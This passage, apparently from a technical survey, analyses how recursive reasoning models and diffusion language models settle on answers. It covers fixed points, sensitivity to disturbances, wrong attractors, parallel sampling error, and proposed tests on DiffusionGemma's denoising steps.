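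In late-solved puzzles, the median change in the answer state jumped from 0.238 just before the solving step to 0.878 at that step, then fell sharply. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the change at the solving step was the largest so far. A small change is therefore a sign that the model has finished, but the model may still be close to finishing when the change is large.

### Stable along the path, sensitive elsewhere

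Krishna and colleagues also measured Jacobian gains at 750 states, taken from 150 puzzles at five steps each. They compared the gain along the path, meaning the direction in which the state was about to move, with the largest gain in any direction. These are the attention model's medians:

| Step | Puzzles | Gain along the path | States with path gain below 1 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
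| 16 | solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 74% | 25.7 |
| 16 | solved later | 2.28 | 24% | 392.2 |
| 16 | never solved | 3.44 | 12% | 529.4 |
| 512 | solved by step 16 | 0.25 | 96% | 26.8 |
| 512 | solved later | 0.31 | 92% | 26.9 |
| 512 | never solved | 2.09 | 30% | 316.9 |

The gain along the path is roughly the length of one step divided by the length of the step before. If it stayed at 0.25, the total movement after the next step would be at most a third of that step's length. But the largest gain was above 1 at every state the researchers examined, so the update was not a contraction in the ordinary sense, even around solved puzzles.

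A small example shows how a state can settle despite a gain of 27. Suppose a disturbance has two parts, u and v, and each step updates them as

u ← 0.25u + 27v, v ← 0.25v.

A disturbance in u alone shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. A disturbance of 0.001 in v first produces 0.027 in u, then 0.0135, 0.0051, 0.0017 and 0.0005. The disturbance grows 27-fold at the first step but is smaller than its original size by the fifth, because the disturbance in v that feeds into u also dies away.

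TRM may work similarly. The most sensitive direction lies almost entirely in the answer state, and the amplified result appears mostly in the working state. Krishna and colleagues mention the possibility of this kind of temporary amplification but do not test for it.

The researchers tracked actual disturbances, each 0.01% as large as the state. In solved puzzles, a disturbance along the attention model's most sensitive direction grew 24-fold in one step, but after 16 steps it had shrunk to 10% of its original size. In the MLP model, the corresponding disturbance grew 6.6-fold in one step and was still 1.91 times its original size after 16 steps, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. A longer run would be needed to tell whether it eventually dies out. In unsolved puzzles, disturbances in every tested direction, including random ones, grew until they were about as large as the state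 itself.

These results come from three trained networks on one kind of puzzle, and the runs stopped at 512 steps, so we don't know what an unsolved run would do later. Puzzle difficulty does not seem to explain the failures. The puzzles that the attention model never solved were slightly easier than the ones it solved by step 16, measured by how many times a conventional solver has to backtrack.

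### HRM's unstable right answers

HRM's training depends on fixed points. To save memory, it computes gradients only through the last part of the recursion. HRM's designers justified this by assuming that the state stops changing once the model has found the answer. Differentiating s* = F(s*) with respect to the weights θ then gives

∂s*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

which is close to ∂F/∂θ alone if J is small.

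Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM's output stays fixed once it reaches the correct answer. It did on the very hard Sudokus that HRM solved. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell blank, HRM kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. In some runs, it found the solution within a few steps and then replaced it with a wrong one. In others, it never got the grid right even though only one cell was blank. This can happen because the architecture doesn't prevent HRM from changing the digits given in the puzzle.

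Ren and Liu suggest that HRM had little practice with nearly finished grids because every training puzzle was very hard. When they added a partly filled copy of each training puzzle and retrained the model, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This supports their explanation and shows that stability on one kind of input need not extend to another, even an easier one.

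Ren and Liu also found that the average loss declined smoothly, but the loss on individual puzzles did not. It usually dropped quickly at first, stayed on a plateau for many steps and then either fell to zero almost at once or never did. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times. The steady fall in HRM's average number of wrong cells, reported in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, therefore does not by itself show that the model refines each puzzle gradually.

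They conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Krishna and colleagues' figures for TRM allow a rough check of whether its solution times fit guessing. Half of the attention model's late solutions arrived by step 62, which is 46 steps after step 16. If the model were guessing with the same chance of success at every step, a quarter would have arrived by about step 35 and three quarters by about step 108. The actual figures were 33 and 130. The longer tail could arise because the chance per step differs between puzzles. But a search that wanders chaotically before reaching the answer could produce similar times, so the agreement does not show that either model is guessing.

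### Wrong fixed points and near misses

Some of HRM's fixed points are wrong answers, which *Flow Reasoning Models* and Ren and Liu both call spurious fixed points. On one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many states on a plane that contained both a correct and a spurious fixed point. States near the correct one reached the solution in one or two steps, while those near the spurious one stayed there for many steps or for the whole run.

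Ren and Liu also counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box. On a straight line from the wrong state to the right one, the count rose slightly before it fell to zero. A process that only reduced this count would therefore get stuck at the wrong state. They say it is too early to conclude that HRM minimises the count.

HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a run that enters the basin of an attracting fixed point never leaves it. If HRM stays near a wrong answer for ten steps and then moves on, that answer was not an attracting fixed point on that run's path. It may be a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others.

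In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found saddles of this kind in several recursive models. They varied the starting state and recorded how long each run took to converge. Neighbouring starting states took similar times on easy problems, but on hard ones the map of times was a fractal, so tiny changes in the starting state could make a run much longer. Slow runs lingered near almost-correct answers, such as a dead end in a maze or a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit.

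They also followed a small model while it learned to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. Around training step 150,000, the wrong ones lost stability and became saddles, and accuracy rose abruptly. An analyst who studied only an early version of the model would conclude that it gets trapped in wrong answers, but later versions only pause near them.

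Trained models can still have wrong answers as attractors. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, report TRM failures that persist through both longer runs and random disturbances. With an external checker picking out any correct answer that appeared along the way, more steps raised TRM's accuracy from 86.0% to 98.2% on Sudoku but left it at 91.6% on mazes. Without the checker, the longer runs lowered maze accuracy to 85.1%. The researchers then had to choose an answer from the run by the model's own halting score, which sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct one.

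This differs from Krishna and colleagues' results, in which the states of most unsolved Sudokus were still changing at step 512. But the path gain was below 1 in 30% of those states, so some may have been settling on a wrong answer. Failures may also take different forms in mazes and Sudokus.

Shi and colleagues escaped the traps by changing the input. They filled in a tentative digit, or restated the puzzle in an equivalent form, and restarted from the same initial state. With an external checker, this raised accuracy to 99.94% on Sudoku and about 100% on mazes. Ren and Liu similarly raised HRM's accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2% by relabelling the digits in nine ways and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted.

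Changing the input changes the update rule, and the new rule has its own fixed points. Shi and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to verify that, in small models trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus, changing the input can remove a wrong attracting fixed point. Relabeling the digits doesn't change the underlying puzzle, so a wrong answer that disappears after relabeling depends on how the network represents the puzzle.

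### What a settled state contains

Decoding information from a settled state does not show how the model uses it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* trained linear probes on HRM's states. At the last step, the probes detected Sudoku rule violations with about 88% accuracy and recognised valid maze paths with about 96%. Removing the direction each probe relied on had little effect on HRM's answers, and no more than removing random directions did.

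They also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. In a model trained with gradients through more of its recursion, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

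Larger interventions had clear effects. Setting HRM's high-level state to zero at every step reduced cell accuracy on Sudoku by 19 points. Freezing that state after the first update reduced accuracy by 9 points, while freezing the low-level state barely lowered it. In mazes, the low-level state carried more of the unfinished path. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze after the first few steps made 43% to 56% of the valid paths invalid, whereas replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

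HRM depends on its states, but the probes did not find the parts it depends on. HRM may still use information about rule violations. The state could encode a violation along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough information in the others. To check this, an analyst could train a new probe after removing that direction. If the new probe works as well as the old one, the intervention did not remove the information about violations.

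### What a settled state shows

A settled state shows that the computation has stopped changing under the current input and update rule, but the answer may still be wrong, as it is at HRM's incorrect fixed points.

A settled state also does not show how the model reached it. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes models in which a large network produces an initial answer and a smaller one refines it until the residual is small. During training, the initial answers moved so close to the fixed point that removing the refinement loop afterwards did little harm. If such a model settles in one or two steps, the large network may have produced nearly all of the final answer. Yoo and colleagues likewise trained a version of ELF to predict the fixed point without self-conditioning, and its text was as good as the original's.

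Matching fixed points are therefore no better evidence of a shared algorithm than matching outputs. For example, the two copying positions can reach agreement by updating in turn or by damping their updates. The response to a disturbance is better evidence, because algorithms with the same fixed points can differ in how a disturbance spreads and fades.

An analyst can test an apparently settled state as follows:

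1. Measure the residual of everything the model carries between steps, before any damping. Compare each state with several earlier ones, so that cycles show up. In a diffusion model, hold the canvas, the temperature and the random draws still.
2. Extend the run, for example from 16 steps to 512. Check that the code allows it. TRM's standard code resets the state after the last permitted step, so Krishna and colleagues had to raise the limit. If the state leaves after a long pause, it was probably near a saddle.
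3. Perturb the state slightly along the path, along the most sensitive direction and in random directions. Follow each disturbance for at least 16 steps, since one step may show only temporary growth. Then try larger disturbances to see how far the state can move and still return to the same answer.
4. Restart from other initial states with the same input. Separately, restart from the same initial state with a relabelled puzzle. Changing the initial state explores the basins of one update rule, while relabelling changes the rule.
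5. Compare basins. Take two different settled states, start runs from points between them, and record both the final answer and the number of steps. If all runs give the same answer, there may be only one basin, even if the times vary a lot. Use many starting points, because on hard puzzles a coarse sample can miss fine structure.
6. Check the answer against the rules of the puzzle. The model's halting score and the stability of its state are not substitutes for this check.

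## Analysing the positions as a distributed protocol

Distributed computing studies how networks of processors reach a joint answer. An analyst can use the same approach to study how positions reach one, as well as whether a run settles. The positions are the processors, and a round is either an attention layer or a whole refinement step, depending on which exchanges the analyst wants to count. The analyst can then ask how far information travels in a given number of rounds, how much each message carries, how positions converge on one of several equally good answers, and what happens when one position holds a wrong value.

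### Distance and bandwidth

In LOCAL, the simplest distributed model, processors are nodes in a graph and send messages of any size to their neighbours once per round. After r rounds, a processor's state can depend only on inputs within r edges of it. If each of DiffusionGemma's 256 positions could send messages only to the positions next to it, a token at one end of the canvas would need 255 rounds to affect the other end.

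Attention connects every pair of positions, so the same argument gives a bound of one round. Distance bounds remain useful for neural cellular automata and convolutional networks, but they rule out almost nothing for a transformer.

Bandwidth is still limited, because an attention head adds up everything it reads into one vector. If that vector has 64 numbers of 16 bits each, the head delivers at most 1,024 bits to a position per layer, however many positions it reads. The channel between the refinement steps of a masked diffusion model is much narrower, because each position passes on only a token, which carries at most 15.6 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

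Two standard models limit bandwidth. In CONGEST, neighbours on a graph exchange only about log n bits per round, where n is the number of processors. The congested clique has the same limit but connects every pair of processors, so it looks more like attention. It has few useful lower bounds. According to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026), known connections to circuit complexity have essentially blocked attempts to prove such bounds.

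### Transformers and massively parallel computation

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use massively parallel computation (MPC), a model that also limits memory. Many machines share an input of n words. In each round, every machine can compute any function of its own memory and send words to any other machines. It can send and receive at most s words per round, where s is much smaller than n.

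Transformers and massively parallel computation (MPC) protocols can provably simulate each other. A transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any deterministic MPC protocol of R rounds, using vectors whose width grows roughly as s⁴, where s is the memory of each machine. An MPC protocol can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, using about one machine for every pair of tokens.

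Neither proof limits the computation inside a position. The first is informative only when s is below n^(1/4) (10 words for 10,000 tokens), because otherwise a single vector could hold the whole input. The theorems therefore describe how depth must grow with input length, but are of little use for determining what a particular 32-layer network can do.

The lower bounds rest on a conjecture about distinguishing one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so small neighbourhoods look the same. The conjecture is that any MPC protocol needs at least on the order of log N rounds to distinguish the two cases. If so, a transformer of limited width needs a depth of that order to decide whether a graph is connected. A network that sends messages only along the graph's edges needs a much greater depth, which grows as a power of N.

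Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on a task that requires following a chain of references. In the sequence baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a was followed by b, so one hop gives b. The last b before that one was followed by c, so two hops give c. Pointer doubling avoids using a separate round for each of the k references. Once every position stores a pointer to where one hop leads, it can read the pointer stored there to find where two hops lead, then four, then eight. The construction needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers.

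The trained models matched this closely. Four-layer networks managed up to 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16, and their attention patterns corresponded to the intermediate pointers. These were autoregressive models answering in one pass, so the rounds here are layers rather than refinement steps. The researchers also compared attention patterns without intervening on them. The result is still a useful warning that a chain of 16 dependencies does not have to take a refining model 16 steps.

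### Masked diffusion as a looped transformer

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) has the closest results on treating refinement steps as rounds. It compares masked diffusion models with padded looped transformers, which have blank positions as working space. A looped transformer with T loops and P blank positions can do anything that a masked diffusion model can do with T steps and P output positions. The reverse holds if the diffusion model has about D times as many positions, where D is the width of the hidden vectors. It needs the extra positions because it passes tokens between steps, while the looped transformer passes whole vectors.

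This equivalence shows how the number of steps limits what a model can compute on an input of length N:

| Refinement steps | What the idealised model can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | Only what circuits of fixed depth can solve, which excludes checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| About log N | All regular languages, meaning patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass |
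| Any fixed power of log N | All problems that parallel computers can solve efficiently |

The model can count the 1s in a bit string in a logarithmic number of steps by combining results in pairs. With eight bits, it can combine four pairs in the first step, two pairs of results in the second and the last pair in the third. Other problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, probably gain little from parallel steps.

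The idealised model has a planner that chooses which positions to fill and may reopen filled ones. The model's position encodings supply quantities, such as remainders after division, that the network can't compute itself. Svete and Sabharwal report no experiments and say such planning may be hard for transformers to learn.

The paper also proves that choosing positions at random removes the advantage of extra steps if the network knows every conditional distribution exactly. Such a network must be able to predict the final answer from the input while all the working is still masked, so the problem was already solvable in one pass.

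Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, prove that diffusion models that write out intermediate steps can match any parallel sampling algorithm in the number of sequential steps. If the model can also revise or remask tokens, it can match the algorithm's memory use too, and it becomes strictly more expressive. In Svete and Sabharwal's setting, a model without revision can match one with revision if it has more output positions, so there revision mainly saves space.

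All of these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that LLaDA has them. The parity task would be a good way to investigate whether it does. Doubling the input should require about one more step if a trained model combines results in pairs, and about twice as many steps if it counts from left to right.

### Two positions that have to agree

Suppose two positions must read "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. The exact belief at the first position is 50% "New" and 50% "Los", and at the second it is 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles". Factorised sampling, which draws both tokens in one step independently, gives:

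| Output | Correct probability | Factorised sampling |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the outputs are mixed names. The mutual information between the positions is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, or 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The KL divergence from the correct distribution to the sampled one is also 1 bit, since log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. Better training would not help, because the predicted distribution at each position is already exact. More attention layers would not help either, because the random draws happen after the layers have finished.

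Coordinating two token positions that are updated in parallel is a symmetry-breaking problem. Identical processors that follow the same deterministic rule on a symmetric network stay identical, so a protocol has to give them names or random numbers. Token positions already have names, because the model's input encodes each one's location. A sampler can therefore fill the leftmost position first and then fill the other conditioned on that token, which gives the correct distribution but takes one more round.

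Taking the most probable token at each position is a poor substitute. If both positions break ties alphabetically, the output is always "Los Angeles". This is a real name, but producing it every time gives the wrong distribution. With a different tie-breaking rule, the output could always be "Los York".

DiffusionGemma's entropy rule handles this case well. Each position has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The sampler accepts the first position but not the second, because accepting both would bring the sum of their entropies, excluding the largest, to 0.69, above the limit of 0.1. The rule works more generally because the joint entropy of several positions is at least as large as the largest individual entropy, so the information that independent draws discard is at most the sum of the others. This bound holds only if the beliefs are accurate, and the rule can be too cautious because it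 separates uncertain positions even when they are independent. Some samplers instead estimate which positions depend on each other, either from attention or with a trained predictor, as in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (2026).

Two positions could also agree in a single round by using the same random number. If it is below 0.5, both choose New York, and otherwise both choose Los Angeles. DiffusionGemma's random starting canvas is visible to every position and could in principle supply this number. Standard training does not reward this, though, because pure noise contains no information about the clean text.

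*Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) reuses randomness differently, by giving each position a fixed random seed. It first guesses all the tokens. As earlier positions settle, it redraws the later tokens with the same seeds. If the distribution at a position has barely changed, the redraw usually gives the same token, so many guesses remain unchanged. The number of rounds grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

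### The cost of checking and the limits of remasking

Total correlation generalises mutual information to more than two positions. It is the sum of the positions' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. If ten positions must all copy one random bit, their total correlation is 10 − 1 = 9 bits.

A sampler could remove the error by drawing all the tokens independently, checking the result and starting again if it is wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, prove that this takes at least exp(TC) attempts on average, where TC is the total correlation in nats. For the two cities that is 2 attempts, and for the ten copied bits it is 2⁹ = 512. The bound applies only to methods that accept or reject a whole block of independent draws. Methods that keep the correct part of a guess can avoid the exponential number of attempts.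 *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (2025) proves a bound close to √n rounds for n positions.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error on artificial sequences of 64 bits, using exact beliefs to rule out network error. Each block of eight bits had seven content bits and a parity bit, which should equal 1 when an odd number of the others do. Independent draws broke this rule in nearly half the blocks. The KL divergence from the correct distribution to the sampled one was only 11 to 13 nats, whether violations were rare in the data or almost impossible. In the other direction, it exceeded 70 nats when the data broke the rule with probability 10⁻⁸. This is roughly as expected, since four broken blocks out of eight, at ln(10⁸) = 18.4 nats each, come to 74. An analyst who reports only the first direction could miss serious contradictions.

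Many samplers remask some tokens and draw them again to repair contradictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't guarantee a correct distribution without verification. They assume that a single remasking step can produce at least one combination with probability zero in the correct distribution. After any finite number of steps, that combination still has a positive probability, so the KL divergence from the sampled distribution to the correct one is infinite.

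This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and it does not apply to every sampler. In the two-city example, a sampler could draw both tokens at once, remask only the second, and draw it again given the first, and the result would be exactly correct. With three or more positions, though, the tokens left unmasked may already contradict each other, in which case there is no correct conditional distribution to draw from.

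The divergence can be infinite even when errors are rare. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so an ordinary autoregressive model fails the same criterion whenever the correct distribution gives any sequence zero probability. Zhang and colleagues accept that remasking can make contradictions rarer. Their theorem is a good reason not to treat a remasked canvas as verified, but only measurement can show how often contradictions survive.

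### How many steps a sampler needs

Committing one token per step avoids the error entirely if the beliefs are exact, but it gives up the speed of parallel generation. Recent theory asks how few steps are enough. One answer depends on the dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy minus the entropy that each position would still have if all the others were known. Two ten-bit examples show how it differs from total correlation:

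| Ten positions | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | An exact two-step schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copy one random bit | 9 bits | 1 bit | Reveal one, then the other nine |
| Random bits with an even number of 1s | 1 bit | 9 bits | Reveal nine, then the last one |

Earlier work showed that masked diffusion can sample in a number of steps proportional to either quantity, up to logarithmic factors. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves the dual total correlation (DTC) bound for diffusion from random tokens and for Gaussian diffusion. If the network's predictions are accurate, these need about DTC/ε steps to bring the KL divergence below ε.

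Chen and Wang also found a case where the type of noise matters. The data consist of e^(κd) random strings of d bits, all equally likely, and the sampler doesn't know κ. With d = 1,000 and κ = 0.2, revealing 279 bits leaves about 750 strings that match by chance, so the hidden bits still look random. Revealing 299 bits leaves an average of fewer than 0.001 strings besides the correct one, so every hidden bit is determined. Nearly all of the change happens within about 20 positions, a range called a critical window.

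For masked diffusion, the window takes up a fraction of the run that shrinks roughly as 1/d. With random-token or Gaussian noise, it shrinks only as 1/√d, so a sampler can find it with about √d queries to the network, ignoring logarithmic factors, while masked diffusion can need d. This gap comes from the width of the window, not from masked diffusion's inability to take back a token, which people often blame for its difficulties. The lower bound assumes that the network's small errors fall in the worst possible places, hiding any useful signal outside the window. A trained network's errors may be less harmful.

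### An exactly solved model

These bounds ignore constants, so they can't predict the error at 10 or 50 steps. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (Baule, 2026) calculates the error exactly for text in which each token depends only on the one before it. It assumes that the network's predicted probabilities are exact, that the sampler reveals positions at random, and that revealed tokens never change.

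Random sequential adsorption is a model from physics in which particles land at random places on a line and stick there. Each particle splits a gap into two smaller gaps, which then fill independently. Revealed tokens also split the sequence into independent gaps, because once a token is known, the tokens to its left provide no further information about those to its right. It is therefore enough to track the number of gaps of each length and the tokens at their ends.

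With N equal steps, the error per token is approximately

(1/N) · [ I(1) − ½ I(2) ]

when N is large, where I(m) is the mutual information between tokens m places apart. Correlations over three or more places cancel out of the formula.

Baule fitted the model to the letters in a collection of Shakespeare's text. Neighbouring letters shared 0.53 nats of information and letters two places apart shared 0.06, which gives an error of 0.50/N per letter for N steps. For 1,024 letters and 50 steps, the total error is about 10 nats. The best possible schedule improved on equal steps by only 0.3%, and a popular schedule that starts with small steps was 20% worse.

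Long-range correlations change the best schedule. Baule also studied chains of two symbols that switch only rarely. When the correlation length was 200 tokens, the best schedule started with small steps and reduced the error about sevenfold. Most of the shared information is available early, before revealed tokens have fixed the symbols around them. Errors late in the run resemble the two-city problem. If a gap has + at one end and − at the other, it contains one switch, but two positions inside it may independently draw − and then +, which adds two more switches.

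The calculations agreed with a full enumeration of short sequences and with 10,000 simulated sequences per setting. They do not involve a trained network, and real text has long-range and hierarchical structure that breaks the assumption about gaps. The formula is most useful as a baseline. If a language model's error falls much more slowly than 1/N, something other than short-range dependence is probably the cause.

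### Choosing positions that separate the rest

Revealing positions in random order is a poor choice when the structure is known. Bansal, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Walk fast but be careful*, reveal the middle position first, then the middle of each half, and so on. If each token depends only on the previous one and the beliefs are exact, this bisection introduces no error. It needs 11 rounds for 1,024 positions. By Baule's formula, revealing positions in random order in 11 equal steps would give an error of about 46 nats.

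Bansal and colleagues trained masked diffusion models on random walks over graphs with 500 vertices, without giving the models the graphs. The researchers knew the graphs, so they could check every step. When they fixed both ends of a walk, the error from drawing dependent positions together was about ten times larger than the error in the beliefs. Small changes to the graph reversed the ranking of the samplers.

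Two simple graphs show why. In the first, a walk starts at a root and follows one of three chains, each two vertices long. A sampler that fills the two lowest-entropy positions at once fills the root and one other position, which identifies the chain, so it always succeeds. A sampler that fills two random positions succeeds 7/9 of the time, because a third of the time it misses the root and draws both chain vertices independently, possibly from different chains. In the second graph, vertices that are known with certainty alternate with corridors of parallel two-vertex paths. The low-entropy rule fills the certain positions first and then often has to fill both positions in a corridor at once. With four paths per corridor and many corridors, random choice has a success rate at least 75 percentage points higher.

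### Tests on a trained model

**Vary the number of rounds and the order of updates.** Researchers have run both tests on trained models. Zhang and colleagues had LLaDA add numbers of up to ten digits:

| Order of filling in | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 76% | 69% | 79% | 84% |
| Random | 87% | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Right to left | 93% | 87% | 94% | 92% |
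| Most confident first | 97% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

Order mattered more than the number of steps. Right-to-left order did better than left-to-right, perhaps because carries travel from right to left. All four orders did worse with 32 steps than with 16.

A sum has only one correct answer, so exact beliefs would give the correct token probability one at every position, and sampling the positions together would introduce no errors. Bansal and colleagues make the same point about Sudoku. The addition results therefore reflect errors in LLaDA's beliefs. A test of agreement between positions needs prompts with several equally good answers, such as the two-cities example, and should count the outputs that mix those answers as the number of steps changes.

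Observing a model's normal behaviour gives weaker evidence than changing its schedule. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 58 benchmarks. Models that came close to autoregressive accuracy usually worked in small blocks, and one of them filled in a single token per step. Within a 100-billion-parameter LLaDA model, however, correct answers were finalised with more tokens per step than incorrect ones. Easy questions could explain this, because they produce both confident predictions and correct answers. The tokens the model finalised together were mostly punctuation, line breaks and stock phrases, which depend little on each other.

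An analyst can corrupt one position and trace the recovery. Miyanishi and Morimura, and later Krishna and colleagues, did this with hidden states in recursive models. Tracing the recovery of a whole canvas in a diffusion language model remains a proposal. For example, the analyst could wait until DiffusionGemma's canvas reads "New York", replace "York" with "Angeles", and continue with the same random draws as the original run. "York" may return, "New" may change to "Los", or the mixed name may survive. The self-conditioning vector at the second position still favours "York", so the analyst should corrupt the token and the vector separately as well as together. In plain masked diffusion, neither committed token can change, so the analyst would look at how the still-masked positions respond.

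An analyst can look for a position that coordinates the others. Changing its token should make the other positions switch together to a matching answer, and fixing its token should leave them nearly independent. The second property matters because a position can influence many others and still leave them dependent on each other. To test for it, the analyst can reveal the candidate's token, draw the remaining tokens in one step, and count contradictions, then compare that count with the result of revealing a different position with similar entropy.

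Bansal and colleagues' bisection sampler improved the trade-off between speed and quality for pretrained language models on text, mathematics and coding, which is evidence that some positions are good to fill first. But the sampler chose the separating positions in those experiments, so it is still untested whether a trained model develops its own coordinators.

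## Reading the denoising steps of a diffusion language model

Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* describes a kind of message passing during refinement, in which confident tokens help resolve the positions next to them until the whole sequence is clear. This may well be right, but logs of denoising steps can't confirm it, because they show only which predictions changed and when. Engels and colleagues collected most of the known cases from such logs, without changing any state partway through a run. The follow-up study that traced letter arithmetic in DiffusionGemma did intervene, but only on a few examples of its own.

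### The length of an answer

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, it predicted padding with near certainty at every position beyond about 55, although it was still unsure of most of the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The researchers converted the padding probabilities into an expected length:

E[length] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

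where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i. Padding only ever follows the text, so 1 − pᵢ is the probability that the text reaches position i. If four positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.1 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate tracked the final length closely after one step and almost perfectly two steps later.

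Messages between refinement steps can't explain the first estimate, because at that point the canvas holds only noise and the self-conditioning vectors are zero. The positions may have exchanged information through attention during that single run of the network. Alternatively, the network could have computed each position's padding probability separately, from the prompt and the position's location.

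A more informative test would check whether the length then affects the wording. An analyst could force padding from position 40 onwards and see whether the model writes two shorter sentences or breaks off mid-sentence. Complete sentences would show that information about the boundary reaches the words before it.

### Smeared words and sentences

When DiffusionGemma writes a function that checks for balanced brackets, the word "bracket" is almost certain to appear in the description at the top. For several denoising steps, the model assigns the word some probability at many neighbouring positions at once. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They saw no smearing when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before.

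A word's probability can be smeared across several positions without any special mechanism. If "bracket" will appear at exactly one of three positions, each equally likely, its exact probability at each position is 1/3. Messages between the positions are needed to settle on one, since three independent draws would produce exactly one "bracket" only 44% of the time. An analyst could look for these messages by fixing "bracket" at one position and checking whether its probability falls at the others.

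Whole sentences can smear too. On the prompt about square numbers between 400 and 800, the predictions at step 3 were a roughly equal mixture of two sentences, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The two-digit answer moved every later word one place to the right. Between steps 4 and 6, the mixture collapsed onto the single-digit version.

Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences and scores each as a whole. The beliefs alone can't establish that the model does anything similar, because they don't record which tokens belong together, and separate uncertainty at each position could produce the same numbers. Fixing the second digit of 12 would help distinguish these possibilities. If the later words all shift right together, the model has kept track of which tokens go with which answer.

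In these examples, the competing sentences differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that DiffusionGemma might also hold two sentences with different meanings at once, but found no convincing evidence of it.

### Two competing palindromes

The follow-up study may have found such a case. The researchers asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in either direction. For the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." It then switched to "All for one and one for all." The second sentence's probability started near zero and rose while the first was still more probable. Removing the second sentence's words from the beliefs from a certain step onwards could prevent the switch.

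The first sentence isn't a palindrome, since its words in reverse order are "all fall leaves when fall leaves all". The second is, so the switch corrected an error. The example is unusually convenient because we know which positions constrain each other. In a seven-word palindrome, the first word must match the seventh, the second the sixth and the third the fifth.

The intervention supports the idea that a runner-up affects later steps through the belief each position carries forward, but it is only one example. The result would be close to trivial if the intervention kept the sampler from drawing those words, so a repeat should remove them only from the self-conditioning vectors. A control should remove the same amount of probability from unrelated words. To test the graph, an analyst could change the second word partway through denoising and see whether the sixth changes more than the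 others.

### Corrected answers and locked-in answers

The square-number answer changed from 9 to 8 as the reasoning after it filled in. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains two similar cases. In one, the model had to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer first. Its top prediction went from −1 to −15 and then to the correct −25, in five steps. In the other, a frog tries to cross a 25-foot pond in 5-foot hops, but the lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to the 5-foot mark. The model's answer to whether the frog can get across changed from "Yes" to "No" in six steps.

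Gemma 4, which has to write its answer before its explanation, answered −1 and "Yes", and then contradicted itself. The comparison shows that DiffusionGemma benefits from being able to change its answer. As with the square numbers, though, the extra steps alone could explain the corrections, and nobody changed the reasoning to test whether the corrections depended on it.

Wang and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion language models sometimes reach a correct answer partway through denoising and then overwrite it with a wrong one.

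In other runs, Engels and colleagues saw the model lock in a wrong answer before its reasoning had settled. This was common when a correction would have shifted the rest of the text, as changing 9 to 12 would, but it also happened when no shift was needed. They suggest that an answer can be corrected only if it stays uncertain until the reasoning has settled.

A feedback loop could produce this pattern. A confident wrong answer influences the explanation, which then appears to support the answer, much as belief propagation counts the same evidence twice in a graph with loops. To test this, an analyst could erase a locked-in answer's token and self-conditioning vector but keep the explanation. If the same wrong answer returns, either the explanation has adapted to it or the prompt alone leads the model to it. Erasing both the answer and the explanation at the same step would help distinguish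 these possibilities.

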